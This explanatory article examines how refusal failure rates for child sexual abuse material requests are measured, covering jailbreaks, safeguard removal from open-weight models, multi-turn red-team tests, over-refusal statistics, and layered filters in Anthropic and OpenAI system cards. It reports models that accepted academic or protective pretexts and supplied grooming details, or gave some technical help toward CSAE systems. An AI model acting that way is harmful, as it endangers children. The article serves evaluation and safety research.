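# How often AI models fail to refuse requests for child sexual abuse material, and how jailbreaking changes the rate

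## What a refusal failure rate measures

Companies that build generative AI models train them to refuse requests for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and many test how often the models fail to refuse. The refusal failure rate is the share of prohibited test requests that a system answers with prohibited content. Developers publish this figure, or a similar one, in the safety documents that accompany new models. The meaning of the figure depends on what the testers asked for, how they graded the answers, how many requests they sent, and whether they tried to bypass the refusal.

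Developers first train a model on a large body of text or images, then use safety training to teach it to decline harmful requests. The model may still be able to produce child sexual abuse material afterwards, even if its original training data contained none. *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Carnegie Mellon University and the child-protection organisation Thorn, describes image models trained on separate pictures of blond people and of people in glasses. The models could then draw blond people in glasses, although no training picture had shown the two together. A model might also combine harmless pictures of children with adult sexual content in this way. Cleaning the training data therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can't produce abuse material, and developers rely on refusal, backed by system-level safeguards (filters and account monitoring outside the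 model).

### CSAM and the wider category

Greijer and Doek (2025) wrote *Terminology Guidelines for the Protection of Children from Sexual Exploitation* for an international working group whose members include UNICEF, INTERPOL and Europol. They recommend "child sexual abuse material" (CSAM) over the older legal term "child pornography", which can suggest that the child consented and that the material is legitimate. In their stricter usage, CSAM shows acts of abuse or focuses on a child's genitals, while "child sexual exploitation material" covers CSAM and all other sexualised material. They note that many organisations use the two terms interchangeably.

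Tests of AI models need a definition of CSAM that covers written text and children who do not exist, so here it means content that sexually depicts or describes a child, whether recorded or generated. Legal definitions vary. Greijer and Doek point out that the UN Convention against Cybercrime, adopted in December 2024, covers visual material and leaves written and audio material optional. The Lanzarote Convention, a Council of Europe treaty, lets states exempt realistic images of non-existent children, and three of the 48 states that had ratified it had done so. A sexual story about an invented child may therefore be a crime in one country and lawful in another. Developers usually test against their own content policy, so two companies can correctly grade the same response differently.

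AI-generated material does harm even when nobody abused a child to make it. It can victimise a real child whose likeness it uses, and offenders use it to groom children. Kale and colleagues add that it gives the police more material to search through before they reach a child in danger.

Child sexual abuse and exploitation (CSAE) is a wider category that includes grooming and the sexualisation of minors as well as CSAM. INTERPOL's *Appropriate terminology* lists the sharing of sexual images of a child, AI-generated CSAM, grooming and livestreamed abuse under technology-facilitated CSAE. For AI systems in particular, OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* names synthetic CSAM, the alteration of existing images, and grooming on a larger scale. A model can fail a CSAE test by giving a groomer advice that contains no sexual content, so CSAE and CSAM failure rates measure different things.

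### Two meanings of "child safety"

A "child safety" score may concern people who misuse a model to sexualise children, or children who use a chatbot and need protection from what it tells them. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) deals with misuse. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) covers both. It describes the company's monitoring for attempts to make sexual content involving minors and its rules against content such as dangerous challenges aimed at young people.

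*MinorBench* (Khoo, Chua and Shong, 2025) tests whether a model protects children who use it. The three researchers, at Singapore's Government Technology Agency, wrote 299 questions like those children ask a school chatbot, about danger, sex, profanity, hate, self-harm and substance use. A model does well by refusing to answer. Many of the questions would be unremarkable from an adult, and the researchers distinguish their subject from the CSAM categories in other tests.

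The study tested six models under four system prompts, the standing instructions that a chatbot's operator writes. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, refused 4.3% of the questions when the prompt said only that it was a teaching assistant for children. It refused 97.0% when the prompt said that it was a maths tutor for 12-year-olds and must not answer anything irrelevant. The model's weights were the same in both runs. Much of the increase probably reflects the ban on irrelevant subjects, which would also rule out a question about the capital of France, rather than a better ability to recognise what is unsuitable for a child. Neither figure measures how the model would respond to an adult who asked it for CSAM.

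### The rate and its relatives

The basic formula is a division:

refusal failure rate = responses with prohibited content ÷ prohibited requests

The main difficulty is deciding which responses count as failures. Suppose testers send 1,000 prohibited requests to a system. The model explicitly declines 940 of them and answers 40 with something harmless, without saying that it is declining. An outside filter blocks 8 requests, and the remaining 12 responses contain prohibited content. The refusal failure rate is 12 in 1,000, or 1.2%. Counting only explicit refusals gives a refusal rate of 94%, and subtracting that from 100% gives a failure rate of 6%, which is five times the correct figure.

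Developers and researchers use several other names for refusal failure rates and related figures. These names have no fixed definitions, so the relations below follow common usage, and each document's definitions need checking.

| Measure | What the tester usually counts | Relation to the refusal failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Answer rate | Responses that engage with the request | Usually higher, since some answers are harmless; equal if every answer contains prohibited content |
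| Violation rate | Responses that break a content policy | Equal if the policy covers the same content and every request is prohibited |
| Attack success rate | Jailbreak attempts that produce prohibited content | The failure rate under those jailbreaks |
| Harmless-response rate | Responses without prohibited content | 100% minus the failure rate |

Some testers calculate attack success rate by dividing successful attempts by all attempts. Others try each goal on a list of prohibited goals many times, then report the share of goals for which at least one attempt worked. On the same data, the second method gives a figure at least as high, and often much higher.

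Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, found that a model's response sometimes states a refusal but then provides what the user wanted, or states agreement but doesn't provide it. They therefore graded each response by the output it contained. Full compliance meant all of the requested output, partial compliance a recognisable part of it, and non-compliance none of it. Two human graders applied this scheme to 100 responses and agreed on every one.

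They then sent 200 harmful requests, across 14 categories of harm, to each of 16 models. The models complied fully in 17% of cases and partially in 4%, and a safety filter blocked the request in another 2%. The failure rate is 17% or 21%, depending on whether partial compliance counts as failure. That choice is easier for CSAM than for most harms, because part of the prohibited content is still prohibited. The blocked requests are successes for the system as a whole, but we learn little from them about the model behind the filter.

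These are averages over many kinds of harm, and the rates vary widely among them. Non-compliance reached 92% for sex-related crimes but only 47% for specialised advice, where a wrong answer is much less serious. Compliance also ranged from 8% to 38% across models. An overall "harmful request" score therefore cannot substitute for a CSAM score, since it could be too high or too low.

The wording of refusals also affects the measured failure rate. In the same study, 10% of refusals were implicit, meaning that no phrase directly turned the request down. Apologies appeared in more than 90% of refusals by OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024, but in only 0% to 4% by early 2026. A program that detects refusals by looking for an apology would have worked tolerably on the older models but would now count many refusals as failures. Graders that read for meaning also make mistakes, which distort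 the measured rate more as the true rate gets smaller.

### Jailbreaks and safeguard removal

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse, typically by disguising the request's purpose. It doesn't change the model's weights, so the model still refuses when the next person makes the same request plainly.

Safeguard removal changes a model's weights to take away its trained tendency to refuse, so requests no longer need to be disguised. Because it requires access to the weights, it mainly concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter.

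Jailbreaking and safeguard removal require different measurements, though people often confuse them because both end with a model that complies. A failure rate under jailbreak describes a model together with a particular set of attacks. A result of 0% means only that none of the attacks the testers tried succeeded, and a new attack can make that result obsolete the next day. A failure rate after safeguard removal describes an altered copy of the model, so the developer's published figure for the original does not apply to it.

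Someone who jailbreaks a hosted chatbot still has to get past any filters and account monitoring the company runs, and the company can retrain the model once it learns of the attack. A person who runs an altered copy at home faces none of these defences. Kale and colleagues consider content moderation infeasible in that setting and report that most AI-generated abuse material now comes from open models. They also describe offenders who train open models further on CSAM. This training makes a model more capable of producing such material as well as less likely to refuse, and a refusal test on the original model cannot measure either effect.

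### What zero failures show

When developers report that a test found no failures, the result is more reassuring if the test included more trials. A trial is one request and the response to it.

Let p be the true failure rate and n the number of independent trials. The chance that a single trial passes is 1 − p, so the chance that all n pass is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that a clean result leaves reasonably open, set that chance equal to 5% and solve for p:

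(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a model refuses all n requests in a test, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | about 6% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 1,000 | about 0.3% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |
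| 30,000 | about 0.01% |

A result of 0 failures in 300 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of 1%, because a system with that rate would show no failures in 300 trials about one time in twenty. The 1% is an upper bound, and the true rate may be far lower. A developer who wants to claim a rate under 0.1% needs about 3,000 trials with no failures. One failure raises the bound to roughly 4.7/n, where n is the number of trials, so the same claim would then need about 4,700 trials.

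Some published intervals don't account for this. In *MinorBench*, GPT-4o-mini refused all 50 questions about sex under the maths-tutor instructions that banned irrelevant subjects, and Khoo and colleagues gave a 95% interval of 100% to 100% for the refusal rate. They used the bootstrap, which measures how much the results vary across new samples drawn at random from the observed results. If the observed results contain no failures, the new samples can't contain any either, so the interval shrinks to a point. The rule of three gives an upper limit of about 6% for the failure rate.

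The bound depends on the trials being independent. Suppose a test finds no failures in 3,000 trials, made up of 100 requests each sent 30 times. If the model always responds to a given request in the same way, the test is equivalent to 100 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3% rather than 0.1%. In practice, responses to the same request will vary somewhat. A standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of repeats and r is the correlation between them. With m = 30 and r = 0.5, the 3,000 trials are equivalent to about 194 independent ones, and the bound is roughly 1.5%. Rewordings of one template cause the same problem as exact repeats but are harder to notice. A report of zero failures should therefore give the number of distinct requests as well as the number of trials.

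Even an independent sample supports claims only about the kinds of requests it represents. A test with no failures on three thousand blunt requests in English puts no upper limit on the failure rate for disguised requests or requests in other languages.

### Repeated attempts

A rate that sounds negligible for one attempt may not be negligible for someone who keeps trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the rest, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

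1 − (1 − p)^k

If the failure rate p is 0.1%, the chance of at least one failure is about 10% in 100 attempts, 63% in 1,000 and 95% in 3,000. The rule of three uses the same calculation, so a developer needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 0.1%.

Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can overstate or understate the risk. Suppose the failure rate is 0.1% because the model never refuses one request in every thousand and always refuses the other 999. A user who picks one of these requests at random and sends it a thousand times still has only a 0.1% chance of avoiding a refusal, so the formula overstates the risk from repeating the same request. It also overstates the risk if the company monitors accounts and closes the user's after the tenth attempt.

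The formula understates the chance of success for an offender who reads each refusal and changes the next request accordingly, because that chance rises as they learn. Once a wording works, the same person can use it again and tell others. Kale and colleagues describe offenders who work together to get round safeguards, so one success may make the next thousand easier. The formula is a poor forecast of what any particular person will manage, and seems most useful as a warning against treating a small p as safety.

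The expected number of failures, unlike the chance of at least one, does not depend on whether the attempts are independent. If a service receives a million prohibited requests and the average failure rate across them is 0.1%, one should expect about 1,000 failures. Dependence between attempts changes how those failures cluster. A test alone cannot establish whether the service's average failure rate is close to 0.1%.

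### From the test to ordinary use

A refusal failure rate is calculated only from prohibited requests, which are a tiny share of what people ask a general chatbot. Suppose, for illustration, that one request in 100,000 seeks prohibited content and that 1% of those succeed. One request in 10 million then ends in a failure, which a company could truthfully report as 0.00001% of its traffic. If it handled a billion requests a day, that would be 100 failures a day. The same system can therefore have a failure rate of 1% in a test and 0.00001% across all traffic, so readers need to know which rate is being reported.

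The mix of prohibited requests in a test also differs from the mix in actual use. Testers may choose unusually hard requests to find weaknesses, which makes the test rate higher than the rate in use. They may also miss what offenders do. Kale and colleagues warn that the requests in such tests may not reflect how offenders behave, and there is no standard CSAM test set to check against because the law restricts who may hold the material. Without evidence about the particular test, I would not assume that its rate is too high or too low.

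The failure rate also depends on whether a company tests the model alone, the model behind its filters, or the product with the operator's instructions in place. *MinorBench*, which covers the easier subject of questions unsuitable for children, shows how much instructions alone can change a refusal rate.

Reports of AI-generated material cannot yield a failure rate for any one model. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children received more than 440,000 reports of AI-generated material related to CSAE in the first half of 2025, according to figures that Kale and colleagues cite. These reports are evidence of a serious problem, but nobody knows how many requests were behind them or how much of the material came from models altered so that they no longer refuse.

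### When a low refusal rate is correct

So far, every request in the denominator has been one that a model should refuse, but many test sets also include legitimate requests, such as those from victims, parents, teachers or moderators. Refusing these requests is called over-refusal. A good model that answers them can look dangerous, because each answer is counted as a failure to refuse.

For *KZ-SafetyPrompts* (Zaghouani, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a team of native speakers wrote 5,717 short prompts in Kazakh, most of them in the voice of a child or teenager, and sorted them into 11 categories. The researchers then sent a random sample of 1,001 prompts, 91 from each category, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. They gave the model a neutral instruction to be helpful and used no jailbreaks.

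GPT-4o refused 28.2% of the prompts overall and 25.3% (23 of 91) in the child-exploitation category. This does not mean that it gave prohibited content in response to the other three-quarters of the child-exploitation prompts, because many of them, as Zaghouani and colleagues explain, are written from a child's point of view and ask for protection. A child who reports that an adult is pressing them for pictures needs an answer. The sorting rule put any prompt whose main subject was the exploitation of a minor into this category, whoever was speaking, so the category could include prompts from both victims and would-be offenders.

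The grading also makes the figure harder to interpret. A program searched each response for key phrases in Kazakh, Russian and English, and counted it as a refusal if the model declined, issued a safety warning or pointed the user to support services. Pointing a frightened child to support services may be exactly the right response, so some of the 25.3% counted as refusals may have been good help. The program could also miss a polite or idiomatic Kazakh refusal and record it as compliance. The researchers acknowledge that it cannot tell harmful compliance from over-refusal and does not assess whether a compliant answer was safe. The sample is also small, and 23 refusals in 91 responses give a 95% interval of roughly 17% to 35%.

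The experiment can't support the paper's larger claim, that the results expose safety gaps which English-only testing would miss, because the researchers sent the prompts only in Kazakh. Running the English translations in the data set, with graders who read the responses, would show whether the language made any difference. Refusals do vary with language in other work that the researchers cite, so it is reasonable to suspect such gaps, but their figure for child exploitation is not evidence of them.

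*MinorBench* may show the same effect. When Khoo and colleagues added a reminder to keep responses safe and appropriate for a 12-year-old, all six models refused less often. GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate fell from 97.0% to 89.3%, and that of o3-mini, another small OpenAI model, fell from 76.6% to 44.1%. The reminder may have led the models to give careful, age-appropriate answers instead of flat refusals. The grader, also a language model, was instructed to count any substantive engagement with a question as a failure to refuse, so it would have marked careful and reckless answers the same way.

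A failure rate used alone also favors models that refuse too much. A system that rejected every message about children and sex would have a refusal failure rate of 0%, but it would also turn away every victim who wrote to it. Testers can guard against this by measuring over-refusal on a second set of requests that are all legitimate. They need to score the two sets separately. If 40 of 100 test requests come from children who need help and the other 60 from offenders, a model that handles all 100 correctly will have a refusal rate of 60%. A model that refused all the children and 20 of the offenders would have the same rate.

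## Anthropic's system cards: child exploitation tests on a text model

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes a system card with each major release, reporting its tests of the model's abilities and safety. The card for Claude Opus 4.5 includes a section on child safety, as do later cards. These sections deal mainly with people who might misuse a model to exploit children. Anthropic's own chatbot, claude.ai, is open only to adults.

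Claude can't generate images, so it can't be tested by asking for an abuse image. It could still write sexual content about a child, advise someone on grooming, or help build a system that makes or distributes abuse material. Anthropic reports its main results under the heading of child safety, with no separate rate for CSAM, so its figures describe the wider category of CSAE.

### How Anthropic tests

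Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, describes a set of single harmful requests covering 16 policy areas in seven languages. Anthropic measures the harmless response rate, which is the share of responses that did not facilitate the requested harm (100% minus the failure rate). A model can pass by refusing or by redirecting the user to something safe.

A matching set of benign requests covers the same policy areas and languages. These requests are about sensitive subjects but are appropriate to answer, and the model's over-refusal rate is the share of them it declines.

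For multi-turn tests, Anthropic's policy experts write a specification of an imaginary user, with a persona, objectives and tactics. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, plays that user and tries to lead the tested model gradually towards a harmful outcome. A conversation passes only if the tested model behaves appropriately throughout. Fable 5.1 did so in 84% of child-safety conversations and 60% of those about suicide and self-harm, but each policy area has its own grading rubric, so scores can't be compared across areas.

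Anthropic does not say in its account of these tests whether a person or a model grades the responses. Its policy experts read transcripts and describe how the model behaved, but that is separate from marking each response as a pass or a failure. The Fable 5.1 card refers readers to the Opus 5 card for the method, and the Opus 5 card refers them to the Sonnet 5 card. The omission matters because a grader that wrongly flagged one harmless response in a thousand would give a model that never failed a failure rate of 0.1%, the rate Anthropic reports for Fable 5.1 on single child-safety requests.

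Anthropic runs each test in two configurations. The first uses the model through the API (the interface that other businesses use to build Claude into their products) with no system prompt, and the second adds the system prompt that Anthropic writes for claude.ai. Neither includes the real-time probes or later monitoring that Anthropic applies in production, so the results don't measure the failure rate of the complete service.

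### Single requests

The table gives the child-safety results as failure rates, with Anthropic's error margins in brackets. The Opus 4.8 row comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, and the other rows come from the Fable 5.1 card, where Anthropic restates its results for earlier models. Mythos 5 is not available on claude.ai.

| Model | Failures, API | Failures, claude.ai | Over-refusals, API | Over-refusals, claude.ai |
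|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% | 0.44% (±0.18) | 0.38% (±0.18) |
| Mythos 5 | 0% | – | 0% | – |
| Fable 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.45% (±0.29) |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.05% (±0.05) | 0.11% (±0.11) | 0.63% (±0.22) | 1.35% (±0.37) |
| Opus 5 | 0% | 0% | 0.15% (±0.10) | 0.19% (±0.17) |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.10% (±0.15) | 0.02% (±0.05) | 0% | 0.17% (±0.17) |

Anthropic has since released newer models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, describes that model's child-safety results in its summary as comparable to Opus 5's. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to its *Announcements*.

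All the models in the table refused nearly every plain request, and they seldom turned away legitimate ones. The failure rates are too low for the test to rank the models. Anthropic publishes no sample sizes for its child-safety tests, though the margins allow a rough estimate. If they are ordinary 95% margins on independent responses, the number of responses n follows from the failure rate p and the margin e:

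n ≈ 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ e²

For Fable 5.1 on the API, the failure rate (p) is 0.001 and the margin of error (e) is 0.0015, which implies about two failures in 1,700 responses. An earlier model had none, but a difference this small could easily be chance. The number of independent trials may be lower than 1,700, because translations of one request into seven languages are not independent of each other.

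The margins of error are also unreliable at rates this low. A failure rate of 0.10% plus or minus 0.15% would range from −0.05% to 0.25%, but a failure rate can't be negative. An exact calculation for two failures in 1,700 responses gives a range of roughly 0.01% to 0.4%. Anthropic gives no margin for its results of 100% harmless, although by the rule of three, 1,700 harmless responses would still be consistent with a failure rate of nearly 0.2%.

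Fable 5.1 did noticeably worse on single harmful requests overall than on those about child safety. Across all policy areas, it failed 5.33% of the time on the API, against 3.66% for Opus 5, 3.33% for Sonnet 5, 3.06% for Fable 5 and 2.91% for Mythos 5. The 1.67-point gap with Opus 5 is larger than the error margins, so it is probably real. Anthropic attributes most of the gap to requests about illegal drugs, with smaller contributions from disordered eating and targeted violence. The model tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical details. Anthropic graded such responses strictly and counted many as failures even though they discouraged drug use.

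This decline says little about child safety, where Fable 5.1 failed about one request in 1,000 rather than one in 19.

### Conversations

The models did much worse in conversations where a simulated user had several turns to persuade them. The figures below are the shares of child-safety conversations in which the model behaved inappropriately at least once.

| Model | Failures, API | Failures, claude.ai |
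|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 11% (±3) | 4% (±2) |
| Mythos 5 | 11% (±5) | – |
| Fable 5 | 12% (±5) | 2% (±2) |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% (±3) | 4% (±2) |
| Opus 5 | 14% (±4) | 1% (±2) |
| Fable 5.1 | 16% (±6) | 0% |

A conversation gives a model more chances to fail than a single request does, but this explains only a small part of the difference. If a conversation had ten turns and each failed independently at Fable 5.1's single-request rate of 0.1%, about 1% of conversations would contain a failure. To reach 16%, the rate would have to be about 1.7% per turn, or 17 times as high. Either the gradual approach makes the model more likely to fail, or the rubric for conversations is stricter about what counts as a failure, or probably both.

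The failures Anthropic describes support this reading. Fable 5.1 reliably refused openly abusive requests about child exploitation, but in some conversations it accepted an academic or protective reason for discussing grooming and gave more operational detail than Anthropic wanted. Anthropic had described similar behaviour in Opus 5, which treated a request for research on grooming as well meant and supplied details that an offender could use. Opus 5 refused once later turns made bad intent clearer, but by then it had already given the information.

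The 16% therefore doesn't measure how often Fable 5.1 wrote sexual content about children. Anthropic doesn't break the failures down by type, so it's unclear how many, if any, involved sexual content.

Anthropic argues that the grooming details would not meaningfully help an offender, because protective literature contains information at the same level. This seems right for general descriptions of how grooming works, which parents and teachers also need. The argument is less convincing for a long conversation, where a model can select information and adapt it to one person's circumstances, which a leaflet can't do. Anthropic's summary does not make clear whether the models did this.

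Anthropic also tested whether the model would help build, automate or scale systems for producing or distributing CSAE content and intimate images made without consent. A small number of responses gave some technical assistance under limited conditions. Anthropic found the model comparable to Mythos 5, and found fewer such responses once it applied production safeguards, including the classifiers it uses against cyberattacks. Anthropic gives no rate for this test, which is an unfortunate omission because technical help with an image system could enable a great deal of abuse material, even though Claude does not generate images itself.

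Fable 5.1 had the highest failure rate on the API of the six models, but the evidence that it is worse than the others is weak. It failed in 16% of conversations, compared with 11% for Mythos 5. The combined margin of error is about eight points, so Fable 5.1 could be from three points better than Mythos 5 to 13 points worse. Anthropic reasonably describes the results as within the margin of error. However, a test this imprecise could miss a real deterioration, particularly one that built up through small changes over several releases.

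The results are imprecise because the tests used few conversations, about 140 for Fable 5.1 on the API and about 290 for Opus 5 by the formula above. The difference is expected because Anthropic combined results for Opus 5 with its "thinking" mode (extra reasoning before an answer) on and off, while Fable 5.1 always has thinking on. In its tests on influence operations, Anthropic generated ten conversations from each of 16 scenarios. If it built the child-safety test similarly, the 140 conversations came from about 14 scenarios, and the true uncertainty is probably wider than the printed margin.

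These results also don't show how well the model would resist a determined attacker. For cybersecurity, Anthropic ran an automated attacker that could call the model up to 400 times, learn when the safeguards had blocked it, and go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. Outside testers also sent thousands of requests. Anthropic describes nothing comparable in its child-safety section. The simulated user in the child-safety tests is persistent and somewhat deceptive, which makes them harder than a list of blunt requests but easier than a sustained jailbreaking attempt.

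### What the system prompt changes

Fable 5.1's failure rate in child-safety conversations fell from 16% to 0% when the claude.ai system prompt was added. Both runs used the same model weights and had thinking on, so the prompt is the likely cause. Opus 5's rate fell from 14% to 1%, but this result is a little harder to interpret because the API figure mixes runs with and without thinking. For the other models tested with and without the prompt, the failure rate fell by about two-thirds or more.

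Anthropic has used system prompts to correct weaknesses that its tests revealed. In its summary for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it said that the models could improve in some areas of child safety, and that updates to the claude.ai prompt had largely fixed the problem. It also changed the prompt for Opus 5 after finding that the model accepted benign explanations too readily. A developer can rewrite a system prompt much faster than it can retrain a model, so this is a sensible way to fix a problem shortly before release.

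If Anthropic wrote the new instructions after reading failed conversations and then tested them on the same scenarios, the improvement may partly reflect instructions fitted to those scenarios, and the model might fail more often in unfamiliar conversations. Anthropic doesn't say whether it kept some scenarios back for the final check. Even without this problem, a true failure rate of about 2% could produce no failures in about 140 conversations.

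The improved figure applies to claude.ai. A business that builds its own product through the API writes its own system prompt, or uses none, so it can't assume that its product will match the claude.ai result. Anthropic encourages these businesses to add safeguards through their prompts, and recommended protections comparable to its own wherever children or bad actors may be among the users. Companies that serve minors must also meet additional requirements under its usage policy. But each business decides whether to follow the recommendations, and Anthropic reports no failure rate for these businesses' products.

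A product with no system prompt would probably fail on this test less often than the API figure of 16%, because Anthropic applies some safeguards to API traffic in production that were removed for the test. Anthropic says these safeguards reduced the weaknesses it found in conversations, but it publishes only the result without them, so the difference in failure rate is unknown.

The prompt appears to cause few refusals of legitimate requests. Fable 5.1 refused none of the benign child-safety requests on the API and 0.17% on claude.ai. Sonnet 5 had the largest increase, from 0.63% to 1.35%. These are all single requests, however, and the prompt made its biggest difference in conversations. A teacher who asks a series of questions about how groomers operate may resemble the simulated users in the harmful set. Anthropic would need to publish results for benign conversations to show whether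 the prompt causes Claude to turn such people away.

### Comparing one card with another

Anthropic's tests change between cards, so the failure rate is hard to track over time. Anthropic (2026) introduced harder safeguard tests with Claude Opus 4.6 in February. A larger change came with a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. *Section 8*, an outside summary of the appendix to that model's card, reports that Anthropic merged its separate evaluations of child grooming and child sexualisation into a single CSAE evaluation.

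A merged score depends on the mix of requests as well as on the model. Suppose a model fails 2% of grooming requests and no sexualisation requests. Its merged failure rate will be 1% if the two kinds are equally common in the test and 1.5% if grooming makes up three-quarters of it. The merged rate can also stay level while the model gets better at refusing one kind and worse at refusing the other. Readers therefore can't compare an older Claude model's grooming score with the CSAE score for Mythos Preview. If they knew the number of requests of each kind, they could combine the old scores into an equivalent rate, provided that Anthropic had kept the same requests.

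*Section 8* gives Mythos Preview an overall harmless response rate of 97.84%, about 1.4 points below Opus 4.6. But the two rates don't cover the same categories. Anthropic had added one for illegal and controlled substances, which later lowered Fable 5.1's overall score, and had split suicide and self-harm from disordered eating. A difficult new category can lower the average even if the model hasn't changed. For example, a model that scored 99.2% in 15 equally weighted categories and 80% in a new sixteenth would average 98.0%. This may explain some of the fall from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

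Figures for a single model can differ between cards. In July, Anthropic reported that Fable 5 on claude.ai failed in 4% of child-safety conversations and refused 0.12% of benign child-safety requests. In September, it reported 2% and 0.45%. Fable 5's overall failure rate on single requests fell from 1.49% to 0.46%, a larger change than many of the differences between models. Anthropic attributes such changes to routine updates of its evaluations, but that may not fully explain them, because the corresponding claude.ai figures for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 did not change. A revised system prompt for Fable 5 would be consistent with these results, though Anthropic doesn't mention one.

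Comparisons between models are most reliable within a single system card, where Anthropic reports the results side by side. To measure a trend from Opus 4.5 to the present, Anthropic would have to run the old models again on a fixed set of requests, with the same grader and system prompt.

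## OpenAI's image generators: failure rates with several layers of protection

Anthropic tested Claude on child safety without the filters it uses in production, whereas OpenAI tests its image generators and their filters together and reports how often a prohibited image would reach the user. The results are in OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, published in April, and its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), published in September. Neither card gives a separate result for images of minors, but the April card gives raw counts for each layer of protection, which can be used to check how several imperfect safeguards combine.

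### The layers

The first layer of protection is in the generator itself. OpenAI filters its training data to remove or reduce harmful material, including sexual content involving minors. It also trains the "thinking" mode of Images 2.0, which reasons and uses tools before generating an image, to turn a prohibited request into a safe one. This works like a refusal, except that the user still gets an image.

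An initial check compares the request with policy before it reaches the generator. A separate monitoring model then examines the text and any uploaded pictures. Images 2.5 also assesses pictures and instructions together, because a harmless photograph and a harmless-sounding instruction can result in a prohibited edit. The monitoring model also examines the finished image and can block it before the user sees it.

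OpenAI also compares uploads with digital fingerprints of known CSAM and uses a classifier from Thorn to look for uncatalogued material. These checks can stop the model from complying with a request about the upload. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* also mentions blocklists from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes CSAM online.

OpenAI monitors users' behaviour over time, and human reviewers check cases that a classifier flags. OpenAI bans users who try to make or upload CSAM, reports them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and looks for banned users who open new accounts. A ban comes too late to stop the image that prompted it, but it limits the user's further attempts.

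Outsiders can see these layers only through the refusals they produce. In *UniSAFE*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) distinguish system-level refusals, where the service blocks the request and returns an error or nothing, from model-level refusals, where the model writes that it declines. They sent harmful scenarios to OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5, both since superseded. Every refusal on image tasks was system-level for both products, while most of GPT-5's refusals on text tasks were model-level. The image generators may still have had safety training, since a filter that acts first hides what the generator would have done.

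GPT-5 produced harmful output in 26.4% to 34.8% of attempts on the four image tasks and 5.5% to 12.7% on the three text tasks. Lee and colleagues conclude that safety training works less well for images, but they wrote different scenarios for images and text, which may explain part of the gap. Comparisons among the four image tasks are more reliable because those tasks share the same intended results. Among them, GPT-5 failed least often when the request was a single piece of text and most often when it had to combine several pictures. These rates cover many harms, and the models did relatively well on sexual content.

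### Counting failures in Images 2.0

OpenAI wrote 3,112 prompts designed to produce images that break its policies, and generated an image from each. A grader judged ten times whether each image broke the policies, and OpenAI used the consensus. OpenAI then worked out whether the request check (its "prompt layer") or the check on the finished image (its "image layer") would have stopped each violating image. Thinking mode made so few violating images that OpenAI ran the same prompts again, for a total of 6,944 images.

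| Measure | Denominator | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating images | All images | 685 of 3,112 (22.0%) | 464 of 6,944 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the image check | Violating images | 598 of 685 (87.3%) | 357 of 464 (76.9%) |
| Caught by the request check | Violating images | 529 of 685 (77.2%) | 222 of 464 (47.8%) |
| Caught by the request check alone | Violating images | 60 of 685 (8.8%) | 49 of 464 (10.6%) |
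| Caught by either check | Violating images | 658 of 685 (96.1%) | 406 of 464 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both checks | Violating images | 27 of 685 (3.9%) | 58 of 464 (12.5%) |
| Safe outputs | All images | 3,085 of 3,112 (99.1%) | 6,886 of 6,944 (99.2%) |

"Safe outputs" are images that didn't violate policy plus violating images that a check would have stopped. Subtracting their share from 100% gives the closest equivalent to a refusal failure rate for the whole system, 0.87% in standard mode and 0.84% in thinking mode. The two modes therefore let through violating images about equally often. The 3.9% for standard mode and 12.5% for thinking mode describe only the checks, so they don't mean that thinking mode is three times as dangerous.

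All these figures depend on the grader. If it misses the same kinds of violations as the monitoring model, the figures leave out the images that both miss. Averaging ten judgements by one grader reduces its random errors but not its systematic ones.

### How failures combine

Suppose a generator produces prohibited content in response to 2% of prohibited requests, and the check on the finished image misses 5% of those failures. The share of prohibited requests that get through is

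2% × 5% = 0.1%

Out of 10,000 prohibited requests, the generator fails on 200, and the check misses 10 of the results.

The 5% has to be the miss rate on this generator's own failures. A developer might instead measure it on a varied collection of prohibited images, most of them blatant. If the requests that defeat the generator are mainly the well-disguised ones, and their results are also hard for the check to recognise, it might miss 30% of them:

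2% × 30% = 0.6%

Now 60 of the 10,000 requests get through, six times as many, even though the generator is no worse and the check would still score 95% on the varied collection. Statisticians call such failures correlated. In the worst case, the check misses everything the generator lets through, and the failure rate is the full 2%.

OpenAI's April counts can be used to test whether the image check and the request check tend to miss the same images. In standard mode, the image check missed 12.7% of violating images and the request check missed 22.8%. If these misses were independent, both checks would miss 12.7% × 22.8% = 2.9% of the images, or about 20. They actually both missed 27. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in twenty, so this is weak evidence of correlation. In thinking mode, independence predicts that both checks would miss 12.0%, and they missed 12.5%,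 so the request check adds nearly as much protection as an independent check would. These figures are averages over every policy category, however, and could hide a strong correlation in one of them.

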